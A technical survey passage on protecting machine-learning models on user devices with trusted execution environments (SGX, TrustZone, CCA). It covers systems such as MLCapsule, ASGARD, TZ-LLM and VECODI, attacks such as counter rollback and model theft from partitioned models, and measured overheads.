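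An attacker needs fewer queries to steal a model that gives more detailed answers. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), confidence scores reveal more per query than labels, although stealing a model from labels alone can still work with more queries. Attackers can also use fewer queries by choosing inputs on which their current copy of the model is uncertain.

### Counting queries, and resetting the count

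MLCapsule can limit the number of queries with a counter. Suppose a customer pays for 1,000 queries. During setup, the provider sends the enclave this limit with the weights, and the count starts at zero. The enclave adds one for each classification and saves the new count in its sealed data. Once the customer has used all 1,000, the enclave returns an error.

The customer can bypass this limit without breaking any encryption. They copy the sealed data while the count is zero, use their 1,000 queries, then restore the old copy and restart the enclave. The old data decrypts correctly and passes every check because the enclave did seal it. The count is zero again, so the customer gets another 1,000 queries, and they can repeat this as often as they like.

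This is a rollback attack. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) explain in *ROTE* that an SGX enclave can't detect it because the processor keeps no record of the enclave between runs. Sealing shows that the data is genuine, but not that it is the latest version. A customer could also run two copies of the enclave at once, each with its own count. Chockler and Gotsman note that SGX and TrustZone both protect a program only while it runs, so someone can revert its stored state once the power is off.

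In the published version of their paper, Hanzlik and colleagues address a simpler trick, in which the customer sets up a new enclave to get a new counter. The provider supplies the weights to each customer only once, so the new enclave would have none. Rollback gets around this check because the old sealed data already contains the weights. The researchers acknowledge that SGX doesn't guarantee that data is up to date, and cite earlier work that proposes hardware counters or help from other machines as remedies.

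The hardware counter must be monotonic, meaning it can go up but never down. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) presents one counter-based solution for SGX. In its basic form, as *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes, the enclave increases the hardware counter whenever its state changes and seals the new value with the data as a version number. When the enclave restarts, it compares the sealed version number with the counter. If the counter is at 1,000 and the version number is 0, the enclave rejects the data as old.

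The diagram in the published version of MLCapsule shows the user receiving the answer before the app stores the updated count. If the app stopped between those two steps, the old count would remain on disk. To prevent this, the enclave would have to increase the hardware counter before releasing the answer.

Monotonic counters on SGX were slow and wore out. Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer, and that the memory holding the counters became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. At one write every 250 milliseconds, it would last a few days. Reinstalling Intel's SGX software or removing the battery that powers the computer's firmware settings deleted all the counters. Enforcing a limit of 1,000 queries would not wear out the memory, but the delay would add 19% to 59% to the 427 milliseconds MLCapsule needs for the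 smaller of its two test networks.

Intel has since removed the counters from its software for Linux, the system on which Hanzlik and colleagues built their prototype. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support notice last reviewed in 2021, says that the counters remain available on Windows 10 and that some Linux users rely instead on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component with its own counters. *CRISP* (2024), which presents a system for protecting stored data, finds that TPM counters are also slow and short-lived. Its system uses a counter in a replay-protected part of eMMC flash storage, which is common in cheaper phones and embedded devices.

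Matetic and colleagues preferred to keep the counts on other computers. In their system, ROTE, an enclave that changes its state sends its new count to enclaves on several other machines and retrieves the latest value from them after a restart. On a fast local network this takes 1 to 2 milliseconds. Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat the scheme only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. A provider could prevent that by running some of the machines, but the customer would then need a network connection for each query, and MLCapsule was meant to work offline.

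Hanzlik and colleagues also describe their own online version. The customer computes a cryptographic hash of the input, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the input directly, and the provider signs it. The enclave answers only if it receives a valid signature for that input. Two different inputs almost never have the same hash, so the customer can't use one signature for two questions. The customer gains nothing by rolling back the enclave, since an old signature only lets them repeat an old question. The provider learns how many questions the customer asks. If there are only a few plausible inputs, it could also hash them all to find out which one the customer used.

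### Detecting stealing and changing the answers

Counting queries doesn't distinguish an attacker from a busy customer, so Hanzlik and colleagues also put a detector in the enclave, *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and colleagues. PRADA keeps a set of a customer's past queries and decides whether to add each new one based on its distance from the earlier ones. Ordinary queries make the set grow steadily, while the artificial queries in known stealing attacks generally don't. If the set grows abnormally, the enclave can stop answering. Juuti and colleagues recommend detection partly because they had stolen models without any confidence scores, which suggests that hiding the scores is not enough.

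Hanzlik and colleagues measured how much PRADA slows the enclave, but not how well it detects model theft there. With 3,000 stored queries, about as many as PRADA would keep after 5,000 ordinary ones, the check took 35 milliseconds in the enclave for small pictures of digits, compared with 2.6 milliseconds outside it. For large pictures of traffic signs, it took 2.2 seconds in the enclave and 440 milliseconds outside. Even at one byte per value, 3,000 of the traffic-sign pictures would take up 416 MB, several times the protected memory.

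Attackers can adapt to this kind of detector by adding harmless queries so that their overall traffic looks normal. *FDINet* (2023), which proposes a different detector, reports that an attacker who knew exactly how it worked could avoid it by sending 252% to 581% more queries. MLCapsule's customers can read the enclave code, which would help an attacker do the same. But the extra queries count towards the limit. With 252% more queries, only about 284 of 1,000 paid queries would help train the surrogate.

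The detector, like the counter, depends on stored data. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) observes that individual queries in an attack on a language model often look plausible, and evidence builds up only over many requests. The enclave therefore has to keep a record of past queries, which a rollback would delete along with the count.

Attackers may also pool answers from several accounts, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes for hosted models. A provider running a server can look for patterns across accounts, but an offline enclave receives only its own customer's queries. MLCapsule therefore gives the provider somewhat less control than a server does, even though the two are equivalent in the theorem. Hanzlik and colleagues argue that detection should be more useful in their system, because each enclave belongs to an identifiable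 person and setting up another takes effort. This is reasonable if the provider checks identities carefully and the enclave eventually reports what it has detected.

MLCapsule also proposes two defences against attackers who want information about the model or its data. One addresses reverse engineering, which the paper defines as inferring details such as the architecture or training method from the model's answers. The strongest known attack used unusual, specially made inputs, so the defence uses a small network trained to recognise them. In a test, this network correctly classified all 500 attack inputs and all 500 ordinary digits, and added 0.832 milliseconds per image. According to the paper, the attack was not designed to avoid detection, and later versions could be much harder to detect. MLCapsule already assumes that the architecture is public, so this defence mainly protects details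 of how the provider trained the model.

The defence against membership inference changes the confidence scores, which tend to be higher for examples from the training set. Let *P* be the list of scores for the possible classes, and *T* the share of each class in the training data. The enclave returns

*P′* = (1 − *cα*)*P* + *cαT*

where *α* is close to 1 for a very confident answer and 0 for one that treats all classes as equally likely. (Formally, *α* is 1 minus the entropy of *P* divided by its maximum.) The provider chooses *c* to set the strength. With ten equally common classes and *c* = 0.4, a score of 100% for "cat" becomes 64%, and the other nine classes get 4% each. The label is still "cat".

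Hanzlik and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 trained to sort pictures into 100 classes. Without the change, the attack separated training examples from others with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. As *c* approached 0.5, the score fell almost to 0.5. The calculation took only 0.026 milliseconds. However, they used an existing attack, and someone who read the formula in the enclave's code might find a way to correct for it. Apps that need only the label can withhold the model's scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, membership inference did no better than guessing.

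### Speed

Hanzlik and colleagues timed their prototype on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700 processor. They compared it with the same calculations run outside the enclave on that processor, averaging 100 runs. MobileNet, the smaller of the two complete networks they tested, is an image classifier designed for phones.

| Network or layer | In the enclave (ms) | Outside (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
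| VGG-16 | 1,145 | 736 | 1.6 |
| MobileNet | 427 | 197 | 2.2 |
| Convolutional layer, 512 × 28 × 28 | 61 | 51 | 1.2 |
| Dense layer, 4,096 × 4,096 | 96.8 | 4.6 | 21 |
| The same dense layer, without compiler optimisation | 128.4 | 40.8 | 3.1 |

The comparison involves no accelerator, so these ratios don't show how much time a customer loses by keeping the model off a graphics processor.

Dense layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output, slow down most. Most of the extra time probably goes on copying and decrypting the weights. A dense layer uses each weight once per input, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it does more calculation for each weight it decrypts. Hanzlik and colleagues suspect instead that the compiler can optimise ordinary code better than code that calls SGX functions. But in their measurements, the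 enclave adds 92 milliseconds to the large dense layer with optimisation and 88 without it, so the extra time hardly depends on the compiler.

Memory caused a larger delay in the first version of the program. The weights of the large dense layer take up 64 MB, and the program also held a complete sealed copy in the enclave while decrypting it. This required 128 MB when only 90 MB was available, so the layer took one second to run. Decrypting the weights in 2 MB pieces removed the need for the second copy and reduced the time to 97 milliseconds.

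Hanzlik and colleagues advised against using the SGX generation they had tested, because a 2018 attack had compromised it. They presented the prototype as a demonstration and said the design would work with any enclave that met their requirements. They also expected every Intel computer to have SGX eventually, but Intel began removing it from consumer processors with the 11th Core generation, according to Phoronix's *Intel SGX Enclaves Were Prone To Crashes On Linux*. On April 2, 2025, Intel shut down the attestation service for the signature scheme that the 2018 paper describes. A provider building MLCapsule on SGX today would have to use one of Intel's newer attestation methods.

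## Running whole models in protected memory on phones and small devices

MLCapsule ran on a desktop computer, with several times as much protected memory as a phone's secure world usually has. A microcontroller's secure world may have only 64 KB. Wang and colleagues write that secure-world software traditionally gives each trusted application a single thread, so a model can't run on several of the phone's processor cores at once. The NPU, which would help most, usually stays in the normal world.

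### What the reported slowdowns compare

Estimates of how much slower a model runs inside a TEE range from about 2 times to 112 times, mainly because researchers use different baselines.

The low figure comes from MLCapsule, whose networks took about twice as long to run inside the enclave as outside it on the same processor. This comparison isolates the slowdown caused by the enclave.

Zhang and colleagues take the figure of 50, which they describe as extra latency, from Slalom, a 2018 design that splits the work between an enclave and a graphics processor. *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection* (2021) gives a similar figure for throughput, with a graphics processor handling over 50 times as many inputs in a given time as a TEE confined to the main processor. Much of that gap would remain without an enclave, because main processors multiply matrices more slowly.

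The highest figure is for language models. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, reports an average latency of 112 times for running the model in a TEE and 1.49 times for its own design, which disguises the weights and computes with them outside the TEE. Both figures are presumably relative to unprotected inference. *LoRO* puts the secure memory of edge devices at 128 MB at most, and Xiong and colleagues attribute hundred-fold delays to paging, which moves data in and out of secure memory when it doesn't all fit. The 112-fold latency therefore probably reflects a shortage of secure memory as well as the lack of an accelerator.

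*FlexServe* (2026), which presents another system for language models on phones, separates these two causes by comparing only computation time. Computation took 30.06 seconds on the main processor in TrustZone and 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world.

An accelerator speeds up some tasks more than others. On the board that Wang and colleagues used, the NPU sped up reading a prompt 12.5-fold but sped up generating the answer with Llama-3-8B only 1.3-fold, because the model generates one token at a time and leaves most of the NPU idle. *TensorShield* (2025) describes a similar limit for image classifiers on a phone development board. With larger images, using the graphics processor made the calculation 3.71 to 9.82 times as fast as in Occlumency, an earlier system that calculates inside the TEE. With the small images of CIFAR-100, computing the sensitive parts in the TEE was quicker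 than disguising them for the graphics processor.

| Source | Protected run | Compared with | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanzlik and colleagues | Image classifiers in SGX | Same processor, outside the enclave | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| *TensorShield* | Image classifiers in a phone board's TEE | Disguised weights on the board's graphics processor | 3.7 to 9.8 (calculation only) |
| *FlexServe* | Language model in TrustZone, main processor | NPU in the normal world | 15.5 (calculation only) |
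| *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection* | Neural networks in a TEE, main processor | Graphics processor | Over 50 (throughput) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Language models in a TEE | Probably unprotected inference | 112 |

### Loading a model in pieces

VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Deep Learning*, made an early attempt to work out how to run a proprietary model in TrustZone. They used OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, which gave trusted applications about 7 MB of memory. Even MobileNet-v2, an image classifier designed for phones, needed 630 MB according to a benchmark they cite. They proposed storing the model as encrypted pieces and loading one piece at a time into secure memory.

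The simplest way to divide a model is by layer, as MLCapsule does, but a single layer can be too large to fit in protected memory. A dense layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs has *n*² weights. If *n* is 4,096 and each weight takes four bytes, the layer takes up 67 MB. The enclave can instead compute *s* outputs at a time, which requires only *s* × *n* weights. If *s* is 256, these take up about 4 MB and fit, but the multiplication becomes less efficient. If the layer's inputs don't fit either, the enclave has to encrypt them, store them outside and decrypt them again for every group of outputs.

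The third proposal changes the network by splitting its later layers into independent branches, each of which needs only some of the previous layer's outputs. The early layers would run in the normal world, where an attacker could read their weights.

VanNostrand and colleagues estimated how much an enclave would slow LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but did not run a complete model in one. They based the estimate on two measurements from a Raspberry Pi 3. Switching between the normal and secure worlds took 75.1 microseconds, and LeNet's 11 layers would require 22 switches. Decryption took 163.7 nanoseconds per block. They concluded that the enclave would add 33 milliseconds to an inference time of 8.23 milliseconds, an overhead of about four times the original time.

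This estimate may be much too high, because it multiplies the decryption time per block by the number of bytes in the model. If a block is 16 bytes, as in AES, decryption would take about 2 milliseconds instead of 31, and the total overhead would be less than half of the original inference time. But the estimate also assumes that the calculations run as fast in the secure world as outside it.

The threat model includes malicious trusted applications and an operating system that returns false results to the enclave. It excludes hardware attacks, side channels and changes to the secure world's software before the device starts. The Raspberry Pi 3 lacks the controller that isolates secure-world memory from the normal world, so it was suitable for measuring overhead but could not have protected a model.

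Later systems managed secure memory better. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe SmartZone, which allocates this memory on demand and runs inference on several threads. But loading a model in pieces is still slow. *Amulet* (2025) reports that the constant traffic between the two worlds can increase latency by orders of magnitude.

### ASGARD: lending the NPU to a protected virtual machine

A phone maker could assign the NPU permanently to the secure world, but then ordinary apps couldn't use it. Lending it to the secure world is difficult because the small operating systems in TrustZone often can't run its driver, the software that operates it. Chip makers often supply drivers as closed code for a mainstream operating system such as Linux. Moon and colleagues describe two earlier workarounds. One used a minimal driver that could only replay jobs it had recorded. The other required changes to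 the secure monitor, the chip's most privileged software, which is also proprietary.

Their own system, ASGARD, runs the model in a protected virtual machine. The virtual machine contains Linux, so the chip maker's driver works there unmodified. Moon and colleagues built ASGARD by extending Android's pKVM hypervisor, and tested it on a Rockchip RK3588S, a commercially available chip with an NPU. The hypervisor lends out the NPU as follows:

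1. While the device starts, the hypervisor takes control of the NPU's reset function and of the IOMMUs, the hardware units that determine which memory each device can reach. Android can't change either of them afterwards.
2. When the virtual machine requests the NPU, the hypervisor gives it sole access to the NPU's control registers.
3. The hypervisor sets the IOMMUs so that the NPU can read and write the virtual machine's memory but no other device can.
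4. When the virtual machine has finished, the hypervisor resets the NPU to remove any leftover data and returns it to Android.

The driver is also written to control the NPU's power and clock, which Android manages. ASGARD therefore gives the driver in the virtual machine dummy addresses for those controls, so its power and clock commands have no effect. Android can take the NPU back at any time, but the hypervisor resets it first.

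The model is delivered and sealed much as it is in MLCapsule. The virtual machine starts only if the phone's bootloader is locked. It returns the answer without confidence scores.

The model's owner has to trust a fair amount of software. ASGARD adds about 2,200 lines of code to a 12,000-line hypervisor. The owner must also trust everything in TrustZone's secure world, because on these chips it can read the hypervisor's memory. The Linux kernel and the driver inside the virtual machine must be trusted too. Moon and colleagues removed features that a single-purpose machine doesn't need, reducing the virtual machine's software image to 17.4 MB.

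ASGARD is fast because the whole model runs on the NPU. In one test, the image classifier MobileNetV1 took 2.01% longer to run with ASGARD than without protection. It ran 4.3 times as fast as in a simulation of ShadowNet, an earlier design that disguises some of the weights and leaves the NPU in the normal world. The test left out the time needed to send data between Android and the virtual machine, which Moon and colleagues say favoured ShadowNet.

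Most of the remaining delay comes from interrupts, the signals that the NPU sends to the main processor. It sends one whenever it reaches an operation it doesn't support. Android receives the interrupt first and forwards it to the virtual machine, which makes delivery 3.7 times as slow as usual. Moon and colleagues reduced the number of interrupts by changing the order of operations. If several unsupported operations don't depend on one another, the main processor can do them all in one go. The table gives the number of exits from the virtual machine and the extra latency compared with an unprotected model:

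| Network | Exits, usual order | Exits, new order | Extra latency, usual order | Extra latency, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 (finds objects) | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 (finds objects) | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder (reads text) | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder (writes text) | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

One network ran faster than its unprotected version, but the unprotected version apparently used the original order and might also have run faster with the new one. All of these networks are small by current standards. The virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, and the text networks processed only 16 tokens, so the results may not carry over to a model with billions of weights.

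ASGARD's threat model excludes side channels and physical tampering with the NPU or its connections. Android still receives the NPU's interrupts, whose timing could reveal parts of the model's architecture. Android could also send false interrupts, which might make the virtual machine continue with incomplete results. Moon and colleagues expect stealing a model this way to be hard, and suggest that the hypervisor could check where interrupts come from.

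### TZ-LLM: loading a language model while it runs

Phones have at most 24 GB of memory, according to Wang and colleagues, so keeping an 8 GB model such as Llama-3-8B in protected memory all day would leave much less for other apps. But loading it for each request makes the user wait. On the board Wang and colleagues used, preparing the model to process a prompt took 11.6 seconds, including 2.3 seconds to start the software, 4.2 to obtain protected memory, 4.1 to read the weights from storage and 0.9 to decrypt them.

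Obtaining memory takes so long because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions. If apps are using part of a region, Linux has to move their data elsewhere first. A hypervisor can protect scattered pages, but it adds a second set of address tables for the processor to consult. ASGARD also relies on such tables. Wang and colleagues found that the second set of tables slowed ordinary programs by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, even when no language model was running, so they chose TrustZone for their system, TZ-LLM.

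TZ-LLM hides much of the loading time by preparing later layers while the model computes earlier ones. This works because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system always knows which weights it will need next. For each part of the model:

1. Linux frees some memory directly after the region that is already protected.
2. The normal world reads the encrypted weights from storage into this memory.
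3. The secure world extends its protection over the memory, which locks out the normal world.
4. The secure world checks and decrypts the weights, then uses them.

When several tasks compete for the main processor, TZ-LLM runs the model's calculations first, then prepares the weights it will need soonest. It can interrupt decryption or memory allocation when a calculation becomes ready. After an answer, it releases memory gradually, starting with the last layers. It keeps the first layers in memory until other apps need the space, so the next request can start without waiting for them to load.

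The order of steps 2 and 3 saves memory. The weights are still encrypted when they arrive, so the normal world can write them straight into their final location instead of a temporary buffer.

Wang and colleagues split the NPU's driver in two so that the normal and secure worlds can share the NPU. The full driver and the code it depends on come to about 60,000 lines, and moving the NPU between two complete drivers takes 32 milliseconds. In TZ-LLM, the normal world keeps the full driver, which schedules jobs and manages power. The secure world has a driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts jobs and detects when they have finished.

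When the language model needs the NPU, the secure driver places an empty job in the normal world's queue. Once this job reaches the front, the normal driver hands over the NPU. The secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to protected memory. Otherwise, a normal-world job that was still running could read the weights. The secure driver also numbers its jobs so that the normal world can't repeat or reorder them.

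Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM with four language models of 1.1 billion to 8 billion weights on an Orange Pi board, which has a chip from the same family as ASGARD's. TZ-LLM reduced the time until the first token of the answer by 77% to 91% compared with a simple TrustZone version that loads everything first and uses only the main processor.

How much slower TZ-LLM is than an unprotected model depends on whether the unprotected model is already in memory. When both had to load from storage, TZ-LLM took 2.5% to 22% longer with 32-token prompts, 22% to 55% longer with 128-token prompts, and 10% to 15% longer with 512-token prompts. The slowdown is largest for medium-length prompts because the main processor becomes the bottleneck. The processor has spare time to decrypt weights with short prompts, when it is often waiting for storage, and with long prompts, when it is often waiting for the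 NPU.

When the unprotected model was already in memory, TZ-LLM's overhead before the answer began was as high as 8.5 times for short prompts, but only 13% to 19% for prompts of 512 tokens. All of these tests ran with other programs occupying much of the memory, which slows allocation. Once the answer had begun, TZ-LLM generated tokens only 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than the unprotected model. Other programs ran up to 6.7% more slowly while the model was processing its prompt.

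TZ-LLM loads every weight, whether or not the model will use it. This wastes time on the first request to language models that contain many alternative groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

The model's owner has to trust the secure world's operating system, the secure monitor, the small driver, the program that runs the model, and the hardware, but not other trusted applications, which may be malicious. The threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks, denial-of-service attacks and attacks on the encryption. The normal world can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long its NPU jobs take. Wang and colleagues say that this may reveal the model's structure but not its weights, and that dummy loading and dummy calculations could hide it.

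### Microcontrollers

Microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances, have far less memory than phones. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to protect models on microcontrollers that have TrustZone-M, a version of TrustZone for such chips. The test board has 192 KB of working memory for the normal world and 64 KB for the secure world. The image classifier used in the paper takes up 76 KB, so it doesn't fit in the secure world even without the software that runs it.

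VECODI runs the model in normal-world memory, but makes that memory inaccessible to other software. It relies on the secure world's ability to change which memory is secure while the device is running:

1. The secure world checks the inference code against a stored fingerprint, marks its memory as secure and decrypts the private weights there. Normal-world software can no longer read them.
2. When a request arrives, the secure world turns off interrupts and marks the memory as non-secure again. The inference code runs in the normal world. The chip has one core, so with interrupts off no other program can run until it has finished.
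3. The secure world erases the temporary data, marks the memory as secure and turns interrupts back on.

Inference code is large and may contain bugs, and a flaw in the secure world could expose the device's other secrets. VECODI, by Kiri and colleagues, therefore runs inference outside the secure world, though a flaw there could still leak the model. VECODI needs 1,523 lines of code in the secure world, compared with 34,865 if the inference code ran there.

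The design can also enforce a query limit. The provider authorises a customer to make a certain number of queries, and the customer signs each request with the next number in sequence. The secure world keeps the count in storage that only it can access. If the device has such storage, a customer can't restore an old count, which they could do with MLCapsule's sealed file.

Kiri and colleagues also wanted to prove that an answer was genuine, since malware on a sensor could fake one. The inference code reads the camera or other sensor itself, and the secure world then signs a statement that this code and model produced the answer. A remote party can check the signature without seeing the picture.

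With VECODI, an inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) more than without it. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, but Kiri and colleagues point out that any system with authenticated answers would need a signature. Decrypting the weights and preparing the memory took 77 milliseconds, but a device would normally do this once per session.

For these measurements, Kiri and colleagues encrypted only the last three layers (about half of the model) and left the rest readable in the device's storage. VECODI can encrypt the whole model, and the preparation time grows in proportion to its size. At that rate, preparing all 76 KB would take about 140 milliseconds, if enough memory were left for the calculations.

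Turning off interrupts could be a bigger drawback, because the test device couldn't respond to anything else for more than a second during each inference. Kiri and colleagues mention emergency braking as a use for verified answers, but a controller that has to react quickly would need a faster chip or a smaller model.

Their attacker controls all the normal-world software and can read the device's storage chip directly. They exclude side channels, deliberately induced hardware faults, invasive hardware changes and attempts to stop the device working. They also assume a controller that restricts which peripherals can read memory directly, because turning off interrupts doesn't stop peripherals from reading it. If the device restarts unexpectedly, decrypted weights may remain in normal-world memory, so the secure world has to erase them during startup.

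### Arm's newer architecture and use in products

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would remove some of TrustZone's limits. According to Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, CCA adds realms, protected virtual machines that the device can create and destroy as needed. The hypervisor that schedules a realm can't read the realm's memory.

*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) measured the overhead and privacy benefits of running models of various sizes in a CCA realm. It concluded that CCA can be a viable way to protect models, but that challenges remain before it can be widely used. Moon and colleagues expect that ASGARD could run on CCA, which would encrypt the model's memory and protect it from flaws in TrustZone's secure world. Leaving a realm takes longer than leaving a pKVM virtual machine, so reducing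 the number of interrupts would matter even more on CCA.

Wang and colleagues say that phones don't yet have the hardware for confidential virtual machines such as realms. The software is also unfinished. In May 2026, developers were still reviewing the fourteenth version of the code that would let Linux's standard hypervisor run realms (Price, 2026).

Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had adopted the TrustZone-based systems for protecting models. Samsung's Knox service uses TrustZone to guard the keys to a model, but the model runs in the normal world. ASGARD and TZ-LLM don't change the chip makers' closed software, but ASGARD changes the hypervisor and TZ-LLM changes the secure world's operating system, and on most phones only the phone's maker can install either change. TZ-LLM may be closer to a product. Wang and colleagues built it on the open-source version of Huawei's commercial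 HarmonyOS and needed to change only about 100 lines of its secure operating system. They also examined the Linux driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and found that they could split it the way they had split TZ-LLM's NPU driver.

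## Splitting a model between the enclave and the graphics processor

ASGARD and TZ-LLM bring a phone's accelerator under the enclave's control, which requires changes to the phone's system software. Partitioning the model instead leaves the accelerator as it is. The owner divides the model into a shielded part, which runs in the enclave, and an offloaded part, which runs on an ordinary graphics processor where the attacker can read it. This is safe only if the model's sensitive information is confined to a small part that can be shielded, so that an attacker who reads the offloaded part learns little more than someone who can only query the model.

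The speed of a partitioned model depends mostly on how much of the computation stays in the enclave. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found enclaves about 30 times slower than graphics processors. If the enclave does a share *p* of the computation, the model takes about (1 − *p*) + 30*p* times as long as it would on the graphics processor alone, ignoring the time to move data between the two. This comes to about 2.5 times as long at a 5% share and 15.5 times at 50%, so partitioning is attractive only if the enclave's share is small.

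### Rules for choosing the shielded part

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts a network's last layers in TrustZone. An ordinary app computes the earlier layers and writes the result to memory it shares with the enclave. A trusted application then computes the remaining layers, whose weights it has decrypted inside the enclave, and returns the answer. Earlier research had found that a network's first layers learn general features, such as colours, while the last layers learn details specific to one task, such as whose face is in a picture. It had also found that the output layer reveals the most about which examples were in the training set.

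Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ with eight image classifiers on a phone development board. Shielding only the output layer made membership inference attacks no better than guessing and added 3% overhead. Using all of the enclave's available memory raised the overhead to at most 10%. These results concern the privacy of the training data and don't show that shielding one layer prevents an attacker from copying the model.

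*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) puts the first layers in the enclave for a different reason: to protect video from home cameras while a company the homeowner doesn't trust analyses it on its own computers. The first layers' outputs still look like the original picture, so they have to stay hidden. Later outputs are smaller and more abstract. Elgamal and Nahrstedt treated an output as private once it had shrunk to about 20 × 20 pixels, and supported this with a study in which ten people tried to recognise the objects. AlexNet and ResNet reached that size in less than half their running time, but GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet needed 80%.

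Serdab can also divide a network between two enclaves on different computers, so that one starts on the next video frame while the other finishes the previous one. This was up to 4.7 times as fast as using a single enclave. Serdab's rule could also help hide a model from the person using it if the first layers contained the valuable weights, although Serdab was not designed for that purpose.

A third rule selects individual weights. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2022 design, which they call Magnitude, that shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU functions. This split works because matrix multiplication is linear. Suppose a matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, −3), and the enclave keeps the first 3. The graphics processor gets the same matrix with a 0 in that position, and for the input (1, 2) it computes (2, −5). The enclave then adds 3 × 1 to the first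 number to get the correct product, (5, −5).

In *SOTER*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) selected layers at random from the middle of the network and rescaled the weights of the others before offloading them. In tests on six models, *SOTER* was about as fast as earlier partitions and as accurate as the unprotected models.

### Filling the gaps from a public model

In work posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested these rules against an attacker who has the public pretrained model. They reviewed 15 designs and excluded five. Three of those couldn't prevent model theft, one needed two TEEs, and one made the model much less accurate. They sorted the other ten into five families and tested one design from each, using the settings in the original papers. They shielded the final classification layer for DarkneTZ, the first four layers for Serdab, 1% of the weights for Magnitude,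 and 20% of the layers for SOTER. The fifth design, ShadowNet, disguises the linear layers and offloads all of them.

The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker infers the protected model's architecture from the offloaded part and the answers, and downloads a public pretrained model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the matching positions in the public model. The combined model now has the owner's weights wherever the owner offloaded them, and public weights everywhere else. (For ShadowNet, the attacker has to undo the disguise first.)
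3. The attacker queries the protected model with a small set of inputs, records the labels, and trains the combined model on them. The result is the surrogate.
4. For membership inference, the attacker uses the surrogate's confidence scores.

An attacker targeting DarkneTZ starts with the correct weights for every layer except the last. Training a new final layer takes little data, and many developers do it to adapt a public model to a new task. The other designs hide different parts of the model, but the public weights give the attacker a reasonable starting point for filling them in.

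The main tests used three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain pictures of everyday objects and animals, and UTKFace contains faces, which the models classified by race. The query limit was again less than 1% of the size of the owner's training set. The baselines were a fully shielded model and an unprotected one.

The table gives the average results for the 12 combinations of model and dataset, as multiples of the attack's accuracy against full shielding. It also gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

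| Design | Shielded part | Stealing, average | Membership inference, average | Surrogate accuracy, ResNet18 | Membership accuracy, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.41% | 50.00% |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 1.16 | 79.28% | 76.31% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 1.25 | 74.84% | 67.55% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 | 70.11% | 81.10% |
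| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 | 78.01% | 82.92% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear functions | 4.28 | 1.39 | 78.51% | 83.73% |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 | 81.63% | 82.75% |

(In the paper's introduction, the figures for no protection are slightly lower, at 4.24 and 1.36.)

None of the partitions came close to full shielding on average. DarkneTZ protected ResNet18 best on CIFAR-100, but the surrogate's accuracy still rose from 15% to 70%, or 83% of the way to the unprotected model's accuracy. Even with the most protective of the five designs chosen for each combination, the surrogates would have been 3.54 times as accurate on average as those trained against full shielding.

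The surrogates also helped find inputs that fool the protected model. Zhang and colleagues made small changes to pictures until the surrogate misclassified them, then gave the altered pictures to the protected model. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, 99.68% of them fooled a model protected by DarkneTZ, and all of them fooled the models protected by Magnitude and SOTER. Only 25.98% fooled a fully shielded model. An attacker may gain more from fooling a face-recognition check or a content filter than from copying its model.

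The defenses sometimes worked better than their averages suggest. On STL-10, the surrogate of an AlexNet protected by SOTER was only 37.60% accurate, compared with 76.55% without protection. For ResNet34, one of two additional networks in the study's appendix, Magnitude nearly matched full shielding on two datasets. The CIFAR-10 surrogate was 14.31% accurate, compared with 12.07% under full shielding and 91.05% without protection. But when Magnitude protected the smaller ResNet18 on the same dataset, the surrogate was 89.92% accurate, a difference that an owner couldn't have predicted from Magnitude's rule.

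### Smaller effects on membership inference

The multiples for membership inference are smaller partly because half of the examples used to test the attack came from the model's training set, so guessing is right 50% of the time and no attack can score more than twice that. On average, the attack was right about 58% of the time against SOTER and about 70% against ShadowNet or an unprotected model. These averages include some models that had memorised much of their training data. The ResNet18 for CIFAR-100 classified 99.99% of its training examples correctly but only 61.69% of new ones, and a large gap like this makes membership easier to infer.

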